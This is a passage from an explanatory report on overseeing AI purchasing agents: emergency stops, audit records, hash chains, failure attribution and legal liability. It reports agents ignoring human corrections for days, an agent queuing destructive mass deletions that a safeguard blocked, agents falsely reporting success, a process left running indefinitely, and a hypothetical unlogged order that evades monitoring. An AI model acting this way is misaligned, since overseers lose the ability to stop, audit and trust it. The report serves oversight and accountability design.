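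Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked all of Drift's connections to Salesforce the next day, according to Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025). By then the thieves had been taking data for up to eleven days, and they had first entered Salesloft's platform more than four months before that. Revoking access faster would have made little difference unless someone had also noticed the theft sooner.

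Short-lived tokens alone might not have helped either. Paganini (2025) explains in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* that the thieves were after refresh tokens as well as access tokens. A program uses a refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user to log in again. A thief with a working refresh token can replace a five-minute access token each time it expires, so the hospital would need to revoke the refresh token too, or tie it to a secret key that the thief does not have.

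The stolen data also contained passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud, and cancelling Drift's tokens did not cancel them. *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*, by the security company Wiz, advised customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift. It adds that the thieves opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August, and that Google had to separately revoke the tokens that gave access to them.

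The hospital could be in a similar position if it rented its purchasing agent from a vendor. The vendor might hold tokens for the hospital's ordering system, and a break-in at the vendor would expose them. The hospital should therefore keep its own list of those tokens and be able to revoke them without waiting for the vendor to confirm a breach.

### The emergency brake

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task. This emergency brake was one of seven rules he proposed for running models inside companies (Constantin, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, 2026). He also said that companies deploying advanced AI should not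 simply rely on assurances from the firms that make the models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI*, 2026).

A month earlier, Microsoft had addressed the same problem in draft rules for its own models. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft wants the code to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It had not yet used the draft in training, so the code is not evidence of how current models behave.

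The brake is the more important of the two because it should still work when the model does not cooperate. Messaging an agent is a poor substitute. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The search ended only when a person stepped in. Newer models may accept corrections more readily, but a brake should not depend on that.

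The main objection is that an abrupt stop can do harm. Anthropic reports that Claude once tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) inside the company and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode blocked the commands. The agent made this mistake, but a person who killed the same processes with a stop button would have lost the same work. At the hospital, a stop between payment and the recording of an order could leave $4,800 spent with no record of what it was for. Stopping every agent at once might also interrupt an urgent order for medicine.

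People should still be able to stop the agents, but this is a good argument for having more than one kind of stop. For most problems, the harness can let each agent finish its current step and then pause it. If an agent has not paused within, say, 30 seconds, or if it is sending patient records to a stranger, the harness should cut it off immediately. Saving the work at regular points also reduces the damage from an immediate stop, because the hospital can return to the last good save.

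The hospital also has to decide who may stop the purchasing agent. Reid and colleagues warn against situations where people can approve an agent's actions but cannot meaningfully intervene. Asha and the other buyers should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone, since an unnecessary pause usually does little harm. Restarting it could require Daniel, its owner. Nobody outside the hospital should be able to stop it, because a supplier could do so to disrupt a negotiation that was going badly.

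### Stopping Asha's agent mid-purchase

Suppose Asha discovers on Wednesday afternoon that her agent is buying from an unapproved supplier. She doesn't know whether it has already placed the order. A sensible procedure would be:

1. Block new orders and payments for this task in the ordering and payment systems. This comes first because it works whatever the agents do, even if their tokens are still valid.
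2. Have the harness refuse to create more agents or send more messages to suppliers. Otherwise, the purchasing agent might respond to the loss of a subagent by creating another.
3. Revoke every token issued for the task, including refresh tokens.
4. Pause all four agents and save their messages, their memory and the status of each order.
5. End the three subagents, and then the purchasing agent. If the parent ended first and something went wrong, the subagents could be left running.
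6. Check for anything that survived, such as a scheduled job or a background process. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had set up a process with no end date.
7. Tell the supplier that the negotiator no longer acts for the hospital and withdraw any open offer. Until then, the supplier's agent could still accept one.

A single control should carry out the first six steps, because Asha can't be expected to remember them in an emergency. Dealing with the supplier requires a person, and what that person can do depends on how far the order has gone:

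| State of the order | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|
| Prepared but not sent | Delete it |
| Sent, with no reply | Ask the supplier whether it arrived, and do not send it again |
| Accepted but not dispatched | Cancel it, if the supplier's terms allow |
| Dispatched | Refuse the delivery or return the gloves, possibly for a fee |
| Paid | Ask for a refund or start a dispute |

Once the supplier has accepted the order, the hospital cannot reverse it alone. It has to rely on the supplier's cooperation, a contract or the law, all of which take much longer than the agents did. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a clearance period, during which either side can withdraw before a transaction becomes final. A 24-hour period would have let Asha cancel an order placed on Wednesday morning and still left her a day to find other gloves.

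If the agent isn't running, the wards still need those gloves by Friday, so someone in purchasing has to take over, starting with a phone call to the approved suppliers. The hospital needs buyers who still know how to do that. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they keep the skills to make them.

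## Recording what agents did and tracing a harm to its cause

Once the agents have stopped, Daniel, who owns the purchasing agent, has to explain how the hospital came to spend $4,800 on unsuitable gloves. He needs records from the time of the purchase, because the subagents may no longer exist.

### What a record has to contain

Every action needs its own record. For the glove order, it might look like this:

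| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The hospital, on Asha's instruction | For whom did the agent act? |
| Instance | Ordering subagent, instance 3 | Which running copy acted? |
| Parent | Purchasing agent | Which agent created it? |
| Instructions received | "Order these for $4,800", with a product code and a supplier number | What did the parent ask for? |
| Authority at that moment | Orders up to $5,000 from any supplier | What could the agent do? |
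| Action | Sent an order to supplier 7731 on Wednesday at 9:26 | What did it do? |
| Confirmed result | Ordering system: order accepted, $4,800 | Did it really happen? |

The confirmed result has to come from the ordering system because agents sometimes report success when they have failed, as Ash did after trying to delete an email. The agents' records also need a shared task number so that Daniel can find them and put them in order.

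He starts with the order and works backwards. He confirms in the ordering system that the subagent bought the gloves from supplier 7731, which is not on the approved list. The subagent's authority covered any supplier, so the system accepted the order. Daniel had limited the agent to approved suppliers, but whoever set up its tokens left that limit out.

The subagent's instructions did not mention the approved list or the type of glove, so the subagent could not have checked either. Daniel follows the parent field to the purchasing agent, which wrote those instructions a minute after the negotiator reported an "approved offer". The negotiator's records contain the message in which the supplier's agent claimed that the finance team had approved the deal. The finance team's records contain no approval. The earliest record is Asha's instruction, which did not say what the gloves were for.

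Daniel now has three faults to fix: a token without a supplier limit, a claim of approval that no agent checked, and an instruction that left out the glove type.

Suppose the records had no authority field. On Thursday, the IT department hears about the purchase and restricts the agent's tokens to approved suppliers. On Friday, Daniel checks the settings and finds the limit he originally asked for. He can no longer tell whether the subagent had permission to place the order or whether the ordering system accepted an order it should have refused. The hospital made the mistake if the permission was too broad, but if the ordering system ignored a narrower permission, the software has a defect that may affect other orders.

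### An architecture for audit records

Daniel's reconstruction stops at the hospital's boundary. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes how several organisations could keep linked records. In one of its examples, a person asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the person ends up with a business-class ticket that they can't cancel. Without linked records, the person can't tell which of the three agents was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

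Under the proposal, each participant records its own part, and all the records carry the same trace identifier and refer to the event that led to them. There are four types:

- **Interaction records** contain prompts, approvals and refusals, as well as conversations between agents.
- **Action records** describe each action at the point where it took effect, such as the ordering system.
- **Delegation records** name who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
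- **Authorization transition records** note every change in an agent's permissions, including approvals, expiry and revocation.

An auditor who replays the authorization transitions in order can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. Daniel could use these records to determine what the ordering subagent's token permitted at 9:26 on Wednesday, regardless of what the IT department did on Thursday.

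Attestation and transparency logs are optional mechanisms that make the records more trustworthy. Attestation provides evidence of what software produced a record and how it was configured at the time. The weakest form is the agent's own signature, and the strongest is a check by a separate verifier. A transparency log is a list in which new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed. It issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed with that content.

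Neither mechanism shows that the contents of a record are true. The hospital could attest the negotiator's software and get a receipt for the supplier's message. It would then have excellent evidence that the negotiator received the supplier's claim, but it could not tell from that evidence that the claim was false.

Kühlewind and Birkholz design the system for auditors who do not trust the agent. An agent's own records can be useful, but a third party has little reason to accept them as proof. Their design therefore calls for an independent service to handle the records. The September version of the draft also describes a simpler arrangement in which each operator keeps its own store and exchanges records with the other side over their existing connection. This arrangement requires more trust in the operators.

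The architecture cannot help if a service refuses to record what happened at its boundary, or if all the parties collude. If the supplier kept no records, the hospital would have only its own records of the negotiation.

### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

The architecture is an individual draft, and even the field names in its examples are placeholders. It will need much more work before different companies' systems can exchange records. Its authors want the IETF to create a working group called AUDIT, for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability.

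In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Kühlewind (2026) circulated a charter on 20 May and asked for comments within two days. On 22 May she requested a "Birds of a Feather" session, a meeting to discuss whether the IETF should take up a subject. The request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argues that existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of what happened, but offer no common way to establish who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed. Most of the proposed work would adapt existing standards, and the only entirely new item was a data model for the records.

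The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's public history doesn't include a reason. The proponents continued anyway. Their May draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, was specifically about AI agents. In the September version, they dropped "AI" from the title and presented the design as useful for other complex software too.

AUDIT got a session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF ruled out presentations of solution drafts and scheduled the most time, 30 minutes, for an open discussion of the group's scope and charter. Speakers presented three use cases, including one about companies whose agents set up cloud services. The IETF also scheduled ten minutes near the end for questions to attendees, but it remains unclear whether it will form the group. A hospital that wants these records now will have to define its own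 format and agree on it with its suppliers.

### What a hash chain can and cannot reveal

Records are useful only if nobody has secretly changed them. For instance, someone in the IT department might edit the token's recorded authority after the glove purchase. A hash chain makes such a change detectable.

A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short string. Changing even one character of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it. If the records are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and h₀ is a fixed starting value, then:

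hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Suppose the log has five records, and someone changes "any supplier" to "approved suppliers only" in r₃. This changes h₃, which changes h₄, which changes h₅. Anyone who kept the original h₅ can recompute the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches. Deleting a record or swapping two of them has the same effect.

This works only if the person who altered the log could not also replace the saved copy of h₅. An administrator who controls both could edit r₃, recompute the later hashes, replace the saved copy and leave a consistent chain. The hospital therefore needs to deposit the latest hash with somebody else at regular intervals, which is one use for a transparency log. If it deposits a hash every hour, an administrator can still rewrite records made since the last deposit without being caught.

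A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. For example, the ordering subagent could place another order, for $900, by using the command line to fill in a supplier's web form that the harness does not monitor. The harness would write no record of it. The five existing records would still produce h₅, so the log would pass every check. Numbering the records doesn't help either, because the harness numbers only the records it writes.

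To find the missing order, the hospital has to compare its log with records that someone else produced. If the bank shows payments of $4,800 and $900 but the agents' log has only one order, the log is incomplete. This is a strong practical reason for services to record actions independently of agents, as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. Comparing records still can't reveal events that leave no trace elsewhere, such as the negotiator reading a file it had no need to see.

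### When the records are incomplete

Attribution means establishing which agent caused an outcome and which principal is accountable for it. It can fail because the records lack the necessary information, because the information is there but nobody can find the decisive step, or because there was no single decisive step. Each problem needs a different remedy, and more logging solves only the first.

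Many logs contain what agents wrote but not what they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a test of failure attribution that also supplies each agent's inputs and the context in which it ran. The largest improvement in results from using full records instead of outputs alone was 76.5%, according to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026). This suggests that the hospital should prioritize saving the instructions each subagent received.

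*TelemetrySuffBench* tests whether a record lets an investigator distinguish the origin of a failure from its later symptoms. Its designers plant a fault at a known point, so they know the right answer. Suppose that, in the glove purchase, the purchasing agent left the list of approved suppliers out of the negotiator's instructions. The first visible sign would be the negotiator's message to an unapproved supplier. An investigator who had only the agents' messages to outsiders would probably blame the negotiator, although it never received the list.

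### When the decisive step is hard to find

Even when a log is complete, somebody has to read it to find what caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this. They created a benchmark called Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and the other was Magentic-One, a general-purpose system with five agents that its developers designed by hand.

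The researchers define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let τ be the full sequence of actions in a failed run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action of agent i at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust what follows. Call the result τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The error is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

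If a run has several decisive errors, the benchmark counts the earliest as the cause.

Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed and then checked one another's work. The benchmark's "right answers" are therefore careful human judgements, and some are debatable.

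Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a model find the error in a log: giving it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step, and some methods did worse than guessing. On Magentic-One's logs, which were much longer, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%.

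Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because each agent acts many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. There are also fewer agents to guess from. If Asha's four agents took 160 actions, a random guess would name the right agent 25% of the time and the right step less than 1% of the time.

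Results have improved a lot since then. In August 2026, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* reported 72.3% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 50.0% in identifying the step. Its method filters the log down to suspicious steps, then passes them to CORRECT, an existing attribution method. The filter alone added 8.1 percentage points to CORRECT's accuracy for the step.

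*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) narrows the search by following how agents pass work to one another. The method starts with the final result and traces it back through handoffs and repeated details such as numbers and identifiers. For the gloves, it would keep all the ordering subagent's steps, then look for earlier steps that mention supplier 7731 or the price of $4,800. It would probably skip most of the price search. A model then reads the selected steps, along with a short overview of the whole run, and identifies the decisive one.

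Luo and colleagues compared their method with ten others on Who&When and on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. With both models they tested, their method identified the exact step most often on each benchmark. It beat the next most accurate method by only 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points, but it used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. For a hospital that wanted to check every failed purchase, the saving might matter more than the extra accuracy.

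These scores are hard to compare across papers because some methods receive the correct answer to the original task and others do not, and some papers report only part of a benchmark. *CatchBench* (2026) says its figures are not directly comparable with those from another test on Who&When, because that test requires both the agent and the step to be right. The general pattern is clearer, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it tested was markedly less accurate at identifying the step than the agent. It also found that its own method and another that relied on a log's structure identified the agent less accurately on some of the longer logs.

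Benchmark failures may also differ from real ones. *CatchBench* describes a newer benchmark with 12,326 runs in which researchers deliberately inserted an error. This makes the right answer certain, but an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent makes on its own. *BLADE* (2026) tests methods on both natural and inserted failures, which seems a better guide to performance in practice.

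A method that finds the right step half the time is useful for deciding where to start reading, but not reliable enough to determine who was at fault. For an occasional dispute, the hospital can have a person read the log. The experts who labelled Who&When spent a little over a minute per step, counting their discussions. At that rate, reviewing the 160 actions in Asha's purchase would take more than three hours, which is reasonable for a $4,800 mistake but not for every delayed delivery.

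### Running the purchase again

A person or model reading the log to trace a harm has to judge what would have happened if one step had been different. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone should actually run the alternative. *TelemetrySuffBench* describes REFLECT, a method that does something similar by repairing a suspected cause and replaying the run.

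Daniel could rerun the purchase in a test environment with the approved list added to the negotiator's instructions, and see whether the agents still choose supplier 7731. He would need several runs with the list and several without it, because results vary between runs. If the agents chose that supplier in 19 of 20 runs without the list and 2 of 20 with it, he would have good evidence that leaving out the list affected the choice.

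Replays have practical limits. The test environment must not place real orders, and the vendor may have updated the model since Wednesday. The hospital also cannot rerun the supplier's agent. It can replay the messages that agent sent, but once the negotiator sends a different message in the replay, nobody knows how the supplier's agent would have replied.

### When no single step was decisive

Some harms have several causes, and reading or replaying the record won't reduce them to one. Suppose three subagents each order $2,000 worth of gloves, and together they exceed Asha's $5,000 limit by $1,000. Cancelling any one of the orders would bring the total to $4,000. If all three count as mistakes, all three are decisive under the definition in Who&When, and its rule of choosing the earliest would blame the first order. But nothing was wrong with that order when the subagent placed it. Blaming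 the last order also seems unfair, since the subagent that placed it may not have known about the others, and the fault is that nothing kept a running total.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions recent work that accepts several defensible attributions for one failure, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark built around multiple perspectives. Accepting several attributions makes the scoring more realistic, but an investigator who receives three defensible answers still has to decide what to do about each.

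Another limitation matters more for accountability. The definition considers only agents' actions, so the cause is always an agent's step. But two of the most important faults in Daniel's reconstruction, Asha's incomplete instruction and the missing limit on the token, were not agents' actions. An attribution tool could correctly report that the purchasing agent made the decisive error and still draw attention away from the people who could prevent the next error.

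A better final report for the hospital would list every point where a reasonable change would have prevented the purchase, and name the person who controls it. Whoever sets up the tokens can add the supplier limit, Asha can specify the gloves, and the vendor can make the harness check claims of approval. This is close to Bovens's strategy of holding each contributor to account in proportion to their part, except that people take the place of the agents, which cannot answer for themselves.

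### Whether stated reasoning shows an agent's reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The negotiator's log might contain "This supplier can deliver by Friday and is within budget, so I will accept." Daniel would naturally treat this as the reason for the choice.

The sentence shows what the model wrote, but it may not include everything that influenced the decision. A model generates its reasoning in the same way as its other text, and nothing ensures that the reasoning is complete. A "trusted by hospitals" badge on the supplier's website could have changed the choice without appearing in the reasoning. Daniel could test this by replaying the choice with and without the badge, much as *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the effect of such cues. If the negotiator chose the supplier much more often with the badge, then the badge influenced the choice, even if the reasoning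 never mentioned it.

Stated reasoning is still worth saving. Text that a model writes before an action becomes part of its context and can affect what it does next, unlike an explanation written afterwards, such as the PocketOS agent's. Reasoning can also reveal what an agent knew. If the negotiator had written "This supplier is not on the approved list, but the deadline is Friday", Daniel would know to look for a problem other than missing information, though the absence of such a sentence would prove very little.

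The hospital may not be able to get the model's reasoning. Kühlewind and Birkholz would include it in interaction records only where the model exposes it, and a vendor may provide only a summary or nothing. The hospital should therefore design its records so that an investigation can succeed without the reasoning, by relying on instructions, permissions and confirmed results, which do not depend on the model describing itself accurately.

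### The price of recording everything

Storage is a fairly small obstacle to detailed logging. The tree in the earlier example had 156 agents and 6,240 actions. If the harness saves the model's entire context at every action, and a context averages 50,000 tokens at about four bytes each, the log takes up about 1.25 gigabytes. Most of that is repetition, since each context contains nearly all of the previous one. If the harness saves only the new text, at perhaps 2,000 tokens per action, the log shrinks to about 50 megabytes. A company could keep thousands of logs that size without much expense.

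Privacy is a harder problem, because a full log of a hospital's agents could include patients' names, staff messages and bank details, and would attract thieves. Sending the full log to an outside transparency log would expose it to more people. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend letting the hospital register only a hash of a conversation and keep control of the conversation. The hospital could later delete the text and leave the hash, which partly reconciles a log that nobody can change with a duty to erase personal data.

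A hash does not always hide the record it was computed from. If a record contained only a price in whole dollars up to $5,000, anyone could hash all 5,000 possibilities and see which one matched. To prevent this, the hospital would need to add a long random value to each record before hashing it and keep that value secret.

Flanagan considers determining liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but a trace identifier shared across organisations carries the same privacy risk as a permanent agent ID. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so only a chosen auditor can read it, or using a different one with each service when the services don't need to match their records. The hospital could use either method with its suppliers, though either would slow an investigation.

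Neither the hospital nor the supplier would want to hand over its full log after a dispute about one order of gloves, because the log could reveal trade secrets. The hospital's log contains the highest price it would have paid, and the supplier's may contain its discount rules and its dealings with other hospitals.

The two sides could reasonably agree to share the messages that crossed the boundary. Both have already seen these messages, so signing and keeping them reveals nothing new. In Asha's case, the messages would prove that the supplier's agent claimed to have the finance team's approval, but they would not explain why. To find out why, the two sides could let an independent auditor read the relevant part of the supplier's log in confidence. They would have to agree to this before they start trading, because a supplier with something to hide is unlikely to agree afterwards. A marketplace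 could require its members to accept such audits.

The hospital also has to decide how long to keep these records. Claude Code's default of 30 days for subagent transcripts would be too short if the dispute over the gloves began three months later. Keeping every conversation for years would create a large store of sensitive material, most of which nobody would read. A sensible compromise is to keep the seven fields for each order, and the messages exchanged with the supplier, for as long as either side could bring a claim. The hospital can delete the rest of the agents' conversations much sooner, unless someone reports a problem first.

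## Who is legally liable for what an agent does

Daniel can now list the people who could have prevented the glove purchase, but he doesn't know who will bear the cost. That depends on two legal questions: whether the order binds the hospital, so that it owes the supplier $4,800, and who pays for the harm that follows. The hospital might have to honour the order and then recover the money from the vendor that rents it the agent. Laws differ from place to place, so suppose the hospital and the supplier are both in Minnesota.

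### Whether the order binds the hospital

Nearly every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that start or respond to transactions without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. Minnesota (*325L.14 Automated Transactions*, Minnesota Revisor of Statutes) and Massachusetts (*Section 14*, Massachusetts General Court) both have this rule. The hospital therefore can't reject the order merely because Asha never saw it.

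Section 14 leaves the terms to the rest of contract law, so not every exchange between agents is a valid contract, and the usual grounds for undoing a contract still apply. The hospital could argue that the supplier's agent induced the order by claiming that the finance team had approved it. The supplier would reply that a hospital has no good reason to take a seller's word about the hospital's own finance team. The hospital would have a much stronger argument if the agent had falsely described the gloves, because buyers have to rely on sellers for that information.

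UETA's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and considered whoever uses a tool generally responsible for the results. In their official comment, they anticipated that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. The act also lets a person undo certain mistakes made while dealing with a program, such as typing 500 instead of 50 when ordering boxes from an automated shop. That rule covers a person's own mistakes, so it probably wouldn't help a hospital whose agent made the mistake.

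The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt more directly with unexpected actions in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the model law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But if the user could not reasonably have expected the action, the other party may not rely on it if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A supplier probably could not rely on a small hospital's order for 500,000 boxes, while an order for $4,800 of gloves would not alert the supplier to a problem. The model law is binding only where a legislature enacts it.

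If Asha had sent a human buyer, the hospital might have had to honour even an order it had forbidden. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a summary of US case law that courts often follow, an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal and that belief is traceable to something the principal did. A private list of approved suppliers would not protect the hospital, because the supplier never saw it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that without such rules, principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the imprudent ones, so third parties could never rely on agents.

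Apparent authority can also outlast real authority. It ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has real authority. If courts applied this rule to software, the hospital could remain bound by the negotiator's promises until it completed the last step of Asha's shutdown procedure and told the supplier.

Courts may not need the rule of apparent authority to hold an AI tool's user liable. Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who drafted the Restatement, suggests that the rule could make someone liable when they present an AI tool to outsiders as able to act for them. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, Mik (2026) replies that if the agent is only a tool, its user is liable anyway. Mik adds that customers may not see the software and the company as separate, and that the rule would be even harder to apply between two AI agents. In the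 glove purchase, perhaps nobody at the supplier held any belief about the negotiator.

### Why the law of subagents does not fit

The law already has rules for chains of human agents. If the hospital hires a purchasing firm, and the firm hires a freelancer to negotiate, the Restatement treats the freelancer as a subagent who acts for both the firm and the hospital. The firm may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority, and it is responsible to the hospital for what the freelancer does. If the freelancer carelessly buys the wrong gloves, the hospital can claim against the firm, and the firm can claim against the freelancer.

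The supplier is in a different position because, under Section 2351 of the California Civil Code, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent is not responsible to third parties for the subagent's acts. A supplier with a complaint about the freelancer would therefore have to pursue someone other than the purchasing firm, most likely the hospital.

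If software replaces the firm and the freelancer, the chain of claims disappears. The hospital cannot sue its purchasing agent, which has no money and no standing in court, and the purchasing agent cannot sue the negotiator. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026), Adrian McCullagh argues that AI systems have no legal personality and so cannot consent, take on duties of loyalty or bear responsibility. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the common-law sense.

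Treating AI agents as legal agents anyway could backfire on the hospital. A principal usually counts as knowing whatever its agent knows, if the fact matters to the agent's duties. Suppose the price-search subagent read a page that correctly described the gloves as unfit for medical use. The hospital would then count as knowing this too, and would struggle to claim that the supplier had misled it. DeMott thinks this rule could simplify litigation over opaque systems. Mik urges caution, because courts developed the rule for human minds and it is hard to extract what information a model holds.

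The vendor that rents out the purchasing agent is a company, so it can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software screens applicants for employers, and a federal court let the applicant proceed with the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) examines the case in light of the common-law meaning of "agent". The hospital's vendor could also be a legal agent if it agreed to buy goods on the hospital's behalf and under the hospital's control, but it will probably describe itself as a software supplier. The hospital can recreate the subagent rule by contract, with a term that makes the vendor as responsible for every subagent as it is for the agent that created it.

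### Negligence, defective products and a company's own systems

The gloves could also cause a physical injury. If they contain latex, for example, a patient with a latex allergy could have a serious reaction. To win a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that the hospital owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. The hospital might well have failed to take reasonable care by letting an agent buy medical goods from any supplier and then putting the gloves on the wards without checking them.

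*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that this method of finding fault assumes human actors, sequential decisions and traceable causes, and that AI agents violate all three assumptions. This seems too pessimistic in the case of the gloves, where someone left the supplier limit off a token, an ordinary human omission that Daniel found in the records. The argument is stronger when applied to the model's developer, whose training influences every decision the agent makes without fully determining any of them.

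Courts also lack a standard for judging whether an AI agent acted carefully. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) points out that courts can compare a broker or surgeon with competent members of the same profession, whereas AI benchmarks rank models without establishing what conduct is acceptable. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes building on factors that courts already consider in negligence and similar cases: control, authorization, reliance, foreseeability and departure from the assigned task. For example, an agent assigned to buy gloves performs the task badly if it buys the wrong ones, but departs from the task if it breaks into a rival supplier's computers to find a lower price.

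Under strict product liability, a claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends this to software, including AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It also helps claimants who cannot examine how a product works. For example, a court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. Cheong and colleagues see this combination of strict liability and presumptions as a template for other AI laws.

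The directive would not help a European hospital that had wasted $4,800. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. The patient could claim, most easily against the maker of the gloves. A claim against the agent's vendor would succeed only if a defect in the software contributed to the injury. US law has a similar gap. Courts in most states reject product liability and negligence claims when a disappointing product causes only financial loss, so the buyer has to rely on its contract.

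The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier to prove. Medsker and Virmani report that the EU has withdrawn the proposal.

A company may also be liable for what a system does simply because the system is its own. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, though its answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada refused a refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

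The tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded about C$650 in damages. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the case still involved negligence. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas Asha's agent spent money. The reasoning would apply easily to the supplier, though. If its agent wrongly described the gloves as suitable for examinations, the supplier could not blame the agent.

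California has turned the point into a general rule. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They aren't automatically liable, because the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. Defendants can also dispute causation or foreseeability, or point to someone else's fault. A vendor in California could argue that the hospital had allowed the agent to order from anyone, but not that the agent chose the supplier by itself.

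Some scholars would treat AI agents like employees, whose employers pay for wrongs they commit in the course of their work. Cheong and colleagues doubt this would work, because courts decide what belongs to a job partly by considering human failings and motives. For instance, drunkenness during working hours may fall within the scope of a sailor's employment but not a truck driver's. AI agents don't drink or run personal errands, so courts would need a different test of when an agent had left its task. Cheong and colleagues still support the underlying idea that whoever can best manage a risk should pay for it.

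### Permission from the user but not from the website

An agent's user or developer can also face legal claims from a company whose website the agent visits. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account at the user's request. Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. On 9 March 2026, a federal district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains the court's view that such access could be illegal if the website prohibited it, even with the user's permission.

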